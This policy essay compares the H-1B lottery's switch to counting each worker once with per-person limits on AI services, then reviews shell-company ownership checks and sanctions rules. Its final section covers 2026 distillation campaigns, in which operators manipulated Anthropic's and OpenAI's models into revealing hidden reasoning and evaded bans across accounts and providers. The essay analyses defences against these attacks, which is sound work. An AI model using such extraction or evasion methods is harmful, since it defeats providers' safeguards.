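Before 2020, employers sent in full petitions, and USCIS drew from those. Starting with the lottery for fiscal 2021, employers entered workers online with a few basic details and a $10 fee. DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) estimates that an entry took 31 minutes to prepare.

Any number of employers could enter the same worker in the lottery, and some workers have several real job offers. A federal court reasoned in 2022 that immigration law allows this, because one provision covers workers with more than one approved petition. But a group of firms could also agree to enter the same person and have the winning firm file the petition. In USCIS's records, that looked the same as a worker with several real offers.

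For fiscal 2024, the last lottery under the old rules, USCIS first drew 110,791 winners from 758,994 eligible entries, according to Constangy's *USCIS overhaul of H-1B process results in far fewer multiple registrations*, a law firm's summary of the agency's data. Each entry therefore had a 14.6 percent chance. If p is the chance for each entry, a worker with n entries wins at least once with probability

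1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

One entry gave about a 15 percent chance of selection, five gave 55 percent and ten gave 79 percent. The calculation treats the draws as independent, which is nearly exact in a pool this large.

A second entry cost $10 and raised the chance of selection by about 12.5 percentage points, so it was worthwhile for anyone who valued the visa at more than $80. Including half an hour of a personnel officer's time, at the rate DHS uses, raised the break-even value to only about $290. Each extra entry also lowered everyone else's odds, which gave workers with one entry a reason to look for another. DHS thought that falling odds might keep increasing the number of multiple entries.

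The table shows the growth and what followed. The figures up to fiscal 2025 come from Constangy, those for 2026 from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), and the preliminary total for 2027 from SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

| Fiscal year | Eligible entries | Entries for workers with more than one | Share of all entries | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% | Online entry for $10 |
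| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% | |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% | |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% | |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% | One draw per worker |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% | Fee of $215 |
| 2027 | 211,600 | not yet published | | Draw weighted by wage, $100,000 charge on hires from abroad |

Workers with more than one entry account for more than three quarters of the growth in entries between 2021 and 2024. The rest came from workers with a single entry, so real demand was rising too. In 2024 about 96,000 workers had more than one entry, averaging a little over four each. A worker with four entries had a 47 percent chance of being selected in the first draw.

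### One draw for each passport

The rule DHS issued in February 2024 let employers enter a worker as often as before, but gave the worker one place in the draw however many employers had entered them. If the worker wins, every employer that entered them may file a petition, and the worker chooses among those employers. A second real offer is still useful, since only employers that entered the worker can file.

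USCIS uses passports to recognize the same worker across entries. Each entry must include the details of a valid passport, and nobody may enter a worker under two passports. DHS first proposed accepting only passports, but it also allowed travel documents after receiving comments about refugees and stateless people.

After the draw, the employer has to submit evidence of the passport used to register with the petition, and the worker has to use that same passport to enter the United States. USCIS can reject the petition or revoke the visa approval if the passport is different, though it may make exceptions, for example for a renewed passport or a change of name on marriage. Someone who won under a borrowed or forged identity would therefore have to keep using it with the consulate, the border officer and the employer.

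DHS had also proposed to bar related companies from entering the same worker, which would have required officials to find out who owned whom. It left that ban out of the 2024 rule and noted that extra entries by related companies should no longer raise anyone's chances. Counting workers instead of applications made it much less important to know which employers were related.

DHS expected the change to save about $2.2 million a year, mostly because employers would have fewer entries to prepare. Workers already needed a passport to use the visa, so the new passport check added almost no work for honest applicants.

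### What happened in the next lottery

Entries for workers who had more than one fell from 408,891 to 47,314, a drop of more than 88 percent according to Bloomberg Government's *Duplicate H-1B Registrations Plummet in Wake of Lottery Overhaul* (2024). Total entries fell by 38 percent, but the number of workers went only from about 446,000 to 442,000, and the number of employers rose slightly, from about 52,000 to 52,700. Nearly all of the lost entries were extras for people who were still in the lottery.

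In the first draw under the new rules, USCIS chose 114,017 workers, about 26 percent, and a worker's chance was the same whether one employer or ten had entered them. Under the old rules, a worker with a single entry had a 15 percent chance in the first draw. The gain is smaller if the later draws of fiscal 2024 are included. USCIS may draw again when the first winners' employers file too few petitions, and by the end of that year it had selected 188,400 entries, or 24.8 percent. But the late winners had waited for months, and some workers can't stay in the United States that long. Workers with many entries lost the most from the change, since someone with ten had a 94 percent chance over all the 2024 draws.

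Some dual nationals could try to get around the new rule by being entered once under each passport. If many had done so, the count of workers should have jumped, but it fell slightly. This comparison would not reveal cheating by a small number of people.

### Separating the unit from enforcement and price

Criminal investigations are the main alternative explanation. USCIS credited both the new selection method and its fraud investigations in fiscal 2023 and 2024. The law firm Fragomen's *United States* (2025) adds that the agency denied and revoked petitions and referred cases for prosecution. Because employers faced the investigations and the new rule at about the same time, it isn't possible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

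Counting people instead of applications would be enough on its own to stop the extra entries. After the rule change, an extra entry for the same worker had no value to a colluding firm, whereas an investigation only adds risk to an entry that is still valuable. Collusion is also hard to prove, because several employers may lawfully enter the same worker and officials need evidence of an agreement. The steady number of employers suggests that investigators had not scared many firms away, but a few firms may have accounted for a large share of the extra entries.

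The fee can't explain the drop in fiscal 2025, because employers still paid $10 per entry that year. It rose to $215 for the following lottery. At the 2024 odds, a second entry at $215 would still have been worth buying for anyone who valued the visa at more than about $1,700. To deter someone who valued it at $20,000, USCIS would have had to charge around $2,500 per entry. At the same odds, honest employers would then have paid about $17,000 in fees, on average, for each worker selected.

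When the higher fee arrived, multiple entries fell by another 83 percent. The number of workers also fell, from about 442,000 to 339,000, according to the accounting firm EY, while the number of employers rose to about 57,600. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) credits the fee with making employers enter only workers they fully intended to hire. Some of the 103,000 missing workers probably had no firm job offer, and the job market may have kept others out. The year before, counting people instead of applications had removed extra entries but not workers.

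The next lottery's results are harder to interpret because two things changed at once. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B hires from outside the country, exempting workers already in the United States on another visa. For the March 2026 draw, DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gave each worker one to four chances, depending on how the offered wage compared with others for the same job in the same area.

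Total entries fell by 38.5 percent. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) mostly attributed the drop to the charge, and one said the weighting changed how companies sponsored workers but not whether many of them did. Their view fits the size of the drop. Employers had been hiring about four in ten new H-1B workers from abroad, so entries would have fallen by about 40 percent if nearly all of those employers had stopped entering workers from abroad. Uncertain policy and weaker hiring in the technology industry probably also contributed.

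Employers owe the $100,000 charge only when they file a petition, not when they enter a worker in the lottery. If ten firms had entered the same worker under the old rule, only the firm that filed would have paid. The charge therefore reduces the number of people who want a visa, but it would have done little to stop a worker who still wanted one from having several firms enter them.

The future of the $100,000 fee is uncertain. A federal judge ruled in June that it was a tax Congress had never authorized, and Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reported that an appeals court refused in July to suspend that decision. In September Trump extended the requirement to September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration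 Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, describes this as renewing a fee that the courts had blocked. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a fee of $103,265 on every petition under the cap, including those for workers already in the country.

The wage weighting did not bring back the old incentive, even though some workers again have several chances. According to Brown Immigration Law's *Final Rule Imposing Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Lottery*, when several employers enter the same worker, the worker gets the weight of the lowest wage level among them. An extra employer therefore cannot improve the worker's chances and may reduce them. The remaining way to cheat is to overstate the job. DHS responded to comments about employers who might manipulate wages, job categories or work locations, and USCIS now asks for more detail about each job in the petition.

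### What carries over to AI

USCIS had several advantages that an AI provider lacks. The first is that a visa is useful only to the person it names. A winner can't sell it, because border officers compare the traveller with the passport. An AI account can produce answers for anybody, and a transfer station's business is passing them on. If workers could sell their visas, brokers would recruit people with passports to enter the lottery, and USCIS would see many separate people, each with one entry.

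A provider that allowed one account per verified person would face the same problem. The rule would cut a pool of 24,000 accounts to 100 if 100 people had opened them all, but it would not shrink the pool if a broker had recruited 24,000 people to open one each.

A worker also has no use for a second visa, so one visa per person satisfies everyone who wins the lottery. A lab collecting training data wants as much model output as it can get, so when the provider limits each person's use, the lab has a reason to look for more people, and it can pay them.

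The last difference is that AI providers often have no individual to count. USCIS could ignore the employers because each entry also named a worker, but much AI use consists of requests sent by a company's software. The customer is then the company, which has no passport. A company registration number is a poor substitute because one owner can register a second company and get a second number.

These differences matter more for some limits than for others:

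| AI limit | Is a second share useful to the same person? | Can the holder pass the benefit on? | Would one share per person work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free credit for new customers | Yes | Yes, but a $5 credit brings a reseller only about 70 cents | Mostly |
| Individual place in a verified tier | Rarely | Yes, though the provider forbids it | Largely, against repeat applications |
| Flat-price subscription | Yes | Yes, for up to about $1,120 a month | Only against people acting alone |
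| Quota for a business | Yes | Yes | No, because the customer is a company |
| Ban on a country or a lab | One is enough | Yes | No |
| Threshold for rented chips | Yes | Yes, by subletting | No, because the customer is a company |

Free credits resemble the H-1B lottery because everyone gets the same small share and can gain more only by appearing as several people. Counting people should therefore remove most repeat claims. It would burden honest customers more than it burdened H-1B workers, though, because someone trying a chatbot doesn't otherwise need to show a passport. A provider could limit this by asking for identification only when a customer claims the credit and letting people who refuse pay from the start. Personhood credentials would reduce the burden further.

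Counting people suits verified tiers even better, because applicants already have to prove who they are. The provider can also ask for the same identity at each login, as USCIS asks for the same passport after the draw. If OpenAI compared the people behind applications, someone it refused as an employee of one company could not simply apply again through another. OpenAI could also borrow the H-1B rule for workers with several employers. If one person qualified through two companies on different terms, it could apply the stricter terms to both, so that a second application would never help.

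Even there, counting people solves only part of the problem. A tier for hacking tools is meant to keep them from dangerous users, and admitting one such user may be enough to defeat that purpose. The lottery rule stops a worker from having ten chances but doesn't help USCIS decide whether the worker should get a visa. As with the wage levels, applicants who can no longer gain from extra applications have more reason to exaggerate in their only one, for example by claiming to defend a network they don't work on.

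The provision on related companies that DHS left out of its 2024 rule is the more relevant precedent for business quotas, bans and chip thresholds. DHS could leave it out because it could count workers instead. A cloud company that rents out chips can count only companies, so it has to find out who owns them.

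## Can the owner behind a company be found? Evidence from shell-company studies and sanctions

A cloud company can learn who owns a customer only if somebody has recorded it truthfully. For many companies, a corporate service provider, which sets up companies for clients and files their paperwork, records the owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects governments to make sure investigators can find a company's beneficial owner. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. Three political scientists tested how well these standards work by posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous.

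### Asking thousands of firms for an untraceable company

For their 2012 report *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation providers in 182 countries. They posed as 21 consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their business confidential. Each consultant asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. A reply met the international standard only if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport.

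Of the providers' replies, 48 percent fell short of that standard, including 22 percent that asked for no identification at all. The other 52 percent includes refusals as well as replies that met the standard. About 2,030 replies offered a company, according to the counts in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). Roughly 30 percent of those offers required no identification, 36 percent required some but not a certified copy, and 34 percent required a certified copy.

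Most emails got no answer. Providers may have been turning away a suspicious customer by not replying, so the researchers wrote to the silent ones again under another name, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that message too, so caution explains little of the silence.

The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach about 12 providers internationally, on average, to get one offer without identification, and 11 in a separate American sample. The average was 25 in tax havens, 12 in other developing countries and only 8 in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues from the same project, also found that firms in rich countries complied less. If firms in poorer countries comply more, the cost of checking can't be the main obstacle.

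The researchers did not buy any companies, and some providers who wrote that they needed no documents might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. The results therefore measure what providers offered and may overstate how many untraceable companies they would have delivered.

### How providers reacted to warning signs

Under the standards, providers should check riskier customers more closely. To test whether they do, the researchers randomly assigned providers different versions of the email. In the baseline version, the sender came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, the sender was a consultant on government contracts in a country known for corruption. In the terrorism version, the sender worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and was a citizen of a country the researchers associated with terrorist financing. Other versions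 mentioned FATF penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The table shows the results outside the main American sample, with the last column calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Version of the email | No answer | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Asked for certified ID, among replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
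| Terrorism risk | 58% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| Mention of FATF penalties | 50% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 32% |
| Extra payment for confidentiality | 50% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

Signs of terrorism clearly reduced both the number of providers who answered and the number who offered an anonymous company. Signs of corruption had almost no effect. Findley and colleagues report that providers who answered the corruption email were less likely to demand certified documents, but the last column shows that nearly all of the decrease came from providers who didn't answer. Those who replied treated a likely corrupt official about the same as a Norwegian consultant.

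Mentioning the international rule or FATF penalties to providers had no measurable effect. But when the email to American providers mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, the share offering a company without asking for identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. American firms know that the tax agency can investigate them, whereas the FATF has no direct power over them.

### Ten years later, and at the banks

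The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. This time 10 percent of the emails produced an offer to sell a company without identification, up from 8.7 percent in the first round. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Among providers willing to sell a company, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30 to about 40 percent.

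Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because they searched for providers more thoroughly the second time and some firms had closed in the meantime. The difference is too small to show that the problem got worse, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

They also compared the first round with a database of each country's laws. Providers tended to comply more where the laws were stricter, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in compliance among jurisdictions. Compliance in the United States was much lower than expected from its laws.

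A shell company usually needs a bank account before it can buy anything, so the bank has a second chance to find the owner. Researchers formed real shell companies with different levels of apparent risk and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts, according to an article from ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists (*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies when answering them, offering them accounts or identifying their owners. The amount of money on offer made no difference either. The researchers think that banks may simply follow routines.

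Advocates of customer checks for computing power have modeled them on banking, yet signs of risk barely changed what banks did. A cloud company would have some advantages, since it could give each very large customer more attention than a bank gives to an email from a stranger. But a rule telling cloud companies to scrutinize "risky" customers more closely would probably change their checks very little unless it specified what they must do differently.

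### Registers that list the owners

If the businesses that form companies don't reliably identify owners, a government can require companies to report their owners to a central register. Britain has had a public one since 2016. According to Companies House, the agency that runs it, the register must include anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions, even without formally owning anything (*Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)*, 2026).

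For years nobody checked the entries in the UK company register. Findley and colleagues found one for a "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was "Heaven". Mandatory identity checks began in November 2025. A year later, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements, and another 11.4 percent were on the way to compliance or facing enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The Insolvency Service announced the first prosecutions in September 2026 (*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*).

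The checks should remove invented people and make stolen identities harder to use, but they don't establish that the person named controls the company. A nominee is someone who lends their name to a company as its director or shareholder, often for a fee, while another person makes the decisions. A nominee with a real passport passes the check. *Signatures for Sale*, a report on nominee services that also used thousands of test requests, calls them a major but underappreciated weakness in ownership transparency. It's too early to know how many false owners the British checks have removed, and the compliance rate doesn't measure that.

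The United States, by contrast, has stopped requiring domestic companies to report their beneficial owners. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, over President Trump's veto. The law required the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, to collect the names of companies' beneficial owners. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent.

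GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the exemption covers more than 99 percent of the companies that previously had to report their owners. Most states collect some names, but these may be managers rather than owners. GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to get the missing ownership information, but the Treasury disagreed.

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a foreigner who owns a company formed in Florida does not have to report anything. A foreign company that registers to do business in a state must still name its foreign owners. The law therefore requires more disclosure from an openly foreign company than from an American front company such as Janford, the Florida firm in the chip-smuggling prosecutions.

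FinCEN also said it would delete the information that Americans had already filed. It is expected to finish by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

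Even at its fullest, the American database would have been little direct help to an AI company, because Congress opened it to law enforcement, regulators and banks but not to the public. Europe has also restricted access. A 2018 European Union law required member states to open their ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down in November 2022, ruling that it seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went further than necessary. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then closed their registers to the public. A 2024 law gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, and a cloud company checking a customer would have to show that it has one too.

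### How a 50 percent rule works along a chain of companies

Once a provider knows the owners, it has to decide whether a restricted owner makes the company restricted too. The US Treasury has the best-known 50 percent rule. Since 2014 it has treated a company as blocked when parties under blocking sanctions together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list.

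Indirect ownership is determined one company at a time, not by multiplying percentages along the chain. If a blocked person owns half of company A, then A is blocked and its stake in any other company counts in full. If A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, the blocked person's economic share of C is 12.5 percent (half of half of half), but C is blocked because B is. The table also includes two companies with combined minority stakes and the effect of the blocked person selling one percent of A.

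| Company | Owners who matter | Blocked person holds 50% of A | Blocked person holds 49% of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocked person | Blocked | Not blocked |
| B | A, 50% | Blocked | Not blocked |
| C | B, 50% | Blocked | Not blocked |
| D | A, 40%, and the blocked person, 10% | Blocked (40 + 10) | Not blocked (only the 10 counts) |
| E | Blocked person, 30%, and a second blocked person, 20% | Blocked (30 + 20) | Blocked |

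If the blocked person sells one percent of A, four companies are no longer blocked, but the person's economic share of C falls only from 12.5 to 12.25 percent. If the buyer is a relative or an employee, the person may control A as before.

The Treasury can block a company by name whatever percentage a blocked person owns, and it advises caution in dealing with companies that a blocked person controls or partly owns. It lifted its sanctions on the energy company En+ in January 2019 after the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70 percent to below 45 percent, but only after also negotiating limits on his votes and changes to the board. A cloud company can't negotiate like that with every customer. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies covers control as well as ownership, but that requires Anthropic to judge who controls each company.

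The bright line's main advantage is that a seller who knows the owners can apply it with simple arithmetic. But it works badly with ownership registers because they use a different threshold. Suppose three blocked people each hold 17 percent of a British company. Together they own 51 percent, so the company is blocked, but 17 percent is too little to put any of them on the register unless they have agreed to act together or have some other form of control.

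### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which applied the Treasury's approach to the Entity List. The rule also counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of their owners, so it applies along a chain of ownership, as in the table (Federal Register, 2025).

Under the rule, an exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner but couldn't find out the size of the stake also had to resolve the question or get a licence. Hiding the size of a stake, which usually helps a buyer, therefore became a disadvantage. But a front company that hid the owner completely would not have triggered the duty.

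The suspension of the rule, part of a trade truce with China, was due to end on November 9, 2026, and the rule would then have returned automatically, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension by two months. On the day the extension took effect, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates suggest that the future of the rule depends more on trade negotiations than on whether it works.

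The rule's effect may have been smaller than the dispute suggests. BIS estimated that suspending it for a year would reduce licence applications by 245. That estimate doesn't count sales that companies would have abandoned without applying. The rule was also in force for only six weeks, which was too short to measure how many subsidiaries it had cut off.

Without a 50 percent rule, officials have to list a company's subsidiaries one at a time. A new shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, according to Findley and colleagues, while adding one to the Entity List requires officials to gather evidence and several agencies to agree. A 50 percent rule removes the need to list subsidiaries that a listed company openly owns. If a nominee owns the subsidiary on paper, officials still have to prove its connection to the listed company.

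### What sanctions on Russia showed

Investigators who trace a crime to a shell company often get no further. In December 2009 Thai authorities found North Korean weapons on a plane in Bangkok. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, but there was no information on who controlled the company. Iran used shell companies in Germany, Malta and Cyprus to hide its ownership of oil tankers.

Evasion of the sanctions imposed on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine was large enough to show up in trade statistics. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov measured it in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a 2023 working paper from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. After the sanctions, exports from the European Union, Britain and the United States to Russia fell, while their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply within months, especially for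 sanctioned goods. Ordinary growth in those economies would not explain why exports of sanctioned goods grew fastest.

The extra trade through these countries was small compared with the direct exports that Russia had lost, so the sanctions still reduced supply on those routes. Trade figures can't show whether a particular shipment continued to Russia, who owned the importer, or how long it takes to replace a front company once officials have listed it.

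American officials evidently found that listing companies by name was too slow. In June 2024 BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to deal with any company that used one of them. The addresses were linked to many shell companies that had shipped sensitive goods to Russia. An address is only slightly harder to replace than a name, and an honest company may use the same building.

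Pressure on banks seems to have raised evaders' costs more. In December 2023 President Biden authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks in China and Turkey then began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, and traders had to find smaller banks or pay intermediaries. Large banks risked losing access to dollars, which was worth far more to them than any trading company's fees.

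The same industry had barely reacted to risky shell companies in the email experiment, where a bank that opened an account for the wrong company faced a remote chance of a fine. This difference, like the American providers' response to the tax agency, suggests that intermediaries check customers more carefully when a particular authority can punish them and they believe it will.

### What an ownership check would catch

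Ownership checks work best on companies that tell the truth. A large Chinese technology group publishes accounts, has auditors and often lists its subsidiaries, so a provider can identify its Singapore branch without an investigation. A lie on the branch's application could also expose the whole group to legal action. For these customers, the wording of the rule matters more than how well the provider investigates. For example, an honest subsidiary can easily answer the headquarters test in the November rule on remote access to chips.

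A check of documents will miss several other customers:

- a company whose named owner is a nominee with a genuine passport
- a company whose restricted owner has sold just enough shares to fall below the threshold
- a company that changes hands after the provider has checked it
- a customer with an honest owner who resells access to someone else.

Checking again at intervals helps with changes of ownership, but only monitoring of use can reveal resale.

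A provider that can't verify a company's owner can let the company buy a small amount and require proof of ownership before it buys more. That proof should include things a newly formed shell company can't easily supply, such as audited accounts, a trading history and an explanation of where its money comes from. Accepting the customer's statement, as many providers in the experiment did, rewards secrecy. Refusing every company with unclear ownership would exclude many honest customers, since most shell companies serve legal purposes such as holding a family's property.

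This works only if the limit on unverified companies is low enough to make splitting expensive. Suppose a cloud company lets each unverified customer spend $1,000 a month. A developer who wants $10 million of computing in one month would need 10,000 companies. At $500 each, a low price for a shell company, they would cost $5 million to set up, and each would need its own bank account to avoid an obvious link. If the limit were $1 million, the developer would need only ten companies, which would cost $5,000, or 0.05% of the order.

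## Do detection and bans reduce evasion or move it elsewhere?

Ownership checks miss resale, so providers also monitor use. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how well their monitoring and bans had worked against distillation. Within weeks, news reports described Chinese developers turning to Google's models instead. If banned users move to a competitor, a provider can stop nearly all abuse of its own service while total abuse across providers barely changes.

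### Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure counts reasoning tokens, the text in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them.

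Reasoning makes good training data because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summaries of the reasoning.

One of Anthropic's three defences restricts what customers can do with the model's reasoning, which the API returns encrypted so that the customer can send it back with the next message. Distillers had found ways to recover the hidden text by changing the conversation around it. The API now rejects conversations altered this way, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic first applied this rule to accounts created on or after August 31, because it saw the most abuse in new accounts, and applies it to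 every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On its newest models, only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can read it, so a distiller can't easily continue in a new account after a ban.

Another defence is a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. The remaining defence penalizes repeated attempts. Anthropic lowers the limits on accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 it has charged for blocked requests. If the classifier stops 99 attempts in 100, a distiller now pays for 100 requests to get one useful answer, whereas it paid for only one when blocked requests were free.

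Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The 90 to 99 percent figure covers all the defences combined, so it doesn't show the effect of the bans alone. The other defences limit what an operator can take from any account, including those Anthropic hasn't found, and may have contributed more.

The figure also includes only the extraction that Anthropic recognizes. If some distillers responded by disguising their requests better, the figure would omit tokens they still obtained.

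Even a large percentage cut may leave a useful amount of data. Nathan Lambert estimated that an exchange in the February campaigns contained roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would total 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and a 99 percent cut would leave 14 to 38 billion. That is more than twice the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training R1. The comparison is rough because Lambert's estimate covers all the text in an exchange, while Anthropic's percentage covers only the reasoning.

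A distiller can also learn from the output that remains visible. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that simple attacks using easily available data improved a model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text, if the attacker then trained the model further by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good answers). OpenAI's internal study found that having the exact reasoning still gave an advantage in cybersecurity tests after such training. Both results may be right for the skills tested, but a count of stolen reasoning tokens is an incomplete measure of what a competitor has learned.

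### OpenAI's campaign and its tests

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

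In November, OpenAI published results from testing attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The average success rate fell from 54 to 0.2 percent for attacks targeting reasoning from an earlier request, and from 22.9 to 0.9 percent for those targeting reasoning in the current request, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). OpenAI used six AI models as the attackers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

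An attacker with many accounts can partly make up for a low success rate with volume. Alibaba's traffic to Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If a campaign of that size sent OpenAI only extraction attempts, a 0.9 percent success rate would still yield about 27,000 pieces of reasoning a day, compared with 687,000 at the old rate. But that much traffic would be easy to notice, so a low success rate and bans reinforce each other.

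OpenAI also said it had acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had increased significantly over the summer. More bans could mean better detection, more attacks, or the same operators returning under new names. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and some of the largest distillation campaigns came afterwards.

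| Company and measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all bans, July to December 2025 | 1.45 million accounts | How many owners returned |
| Anthropic, reasoning tokens extracted, October 2026 | 90 to 99 percent fewer | Unrecognized extraction, and use of other providers |
| OpenAI, success of test attacks on earlier reasoning | 54 percent to 0.2 percent | How real attackers adapt |
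| OpenAI, success of test attacks on current reasoning | 22.9 percent to 0.9 percent | The same |
| OpenAI, accounts acted on per week in 2026 | Thousands to tens of thousands | How many owners returned |

### Distillers turn to Google

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere after a crackdown. Something similar may have happened with model distillation in late 2026. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, published on November 26, relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A week later, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese developers were also distilling Google's latest models.

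*Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report that Google DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for its Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon models. The report did not name the firms, and Google had not commented publicly. Google was also banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026).

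The timing fits displacement, but the newness of the Gemini models could also explain it. Distillers seek out new models even when no provider is blocking them, as MiniMax did with Claude. The OpenAI campaign began in July, and Anthropic's count of Moonshot's traffic runs until that month, so Moonshot had also been using more than one provider for months, if Anthropic and OpenAI have identified it correctly. Google could help distinguish the two explanations by checking whether suspicious demand also rose for its older models, and whether it rose when its competitors tightened their defences or when Gemini 4 came out.

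Displacement can also be partial. Suppose a lab extracts 100 units of data a month from Anthropic, and new defences cut that to 5. If the lab then takes 60 units from Google instead, Anthropic can truthfully report a 95 percent reduction, but the lab's total has fallen by only 35 percent.

How much a lab loses by switching to another company's model depends on what it wants from the model. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that most distillation uses large amounts of model output to process and refine existing data. Many companies' models can do that work, though one is usually best. A lab trying to improve one skill may gain a great deal from the leading model at that skill, so it would lose more without access. Constantin reports that Zhipu's next flagship model is running late. A crackdown could cause such a delay, but so could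 many other things.

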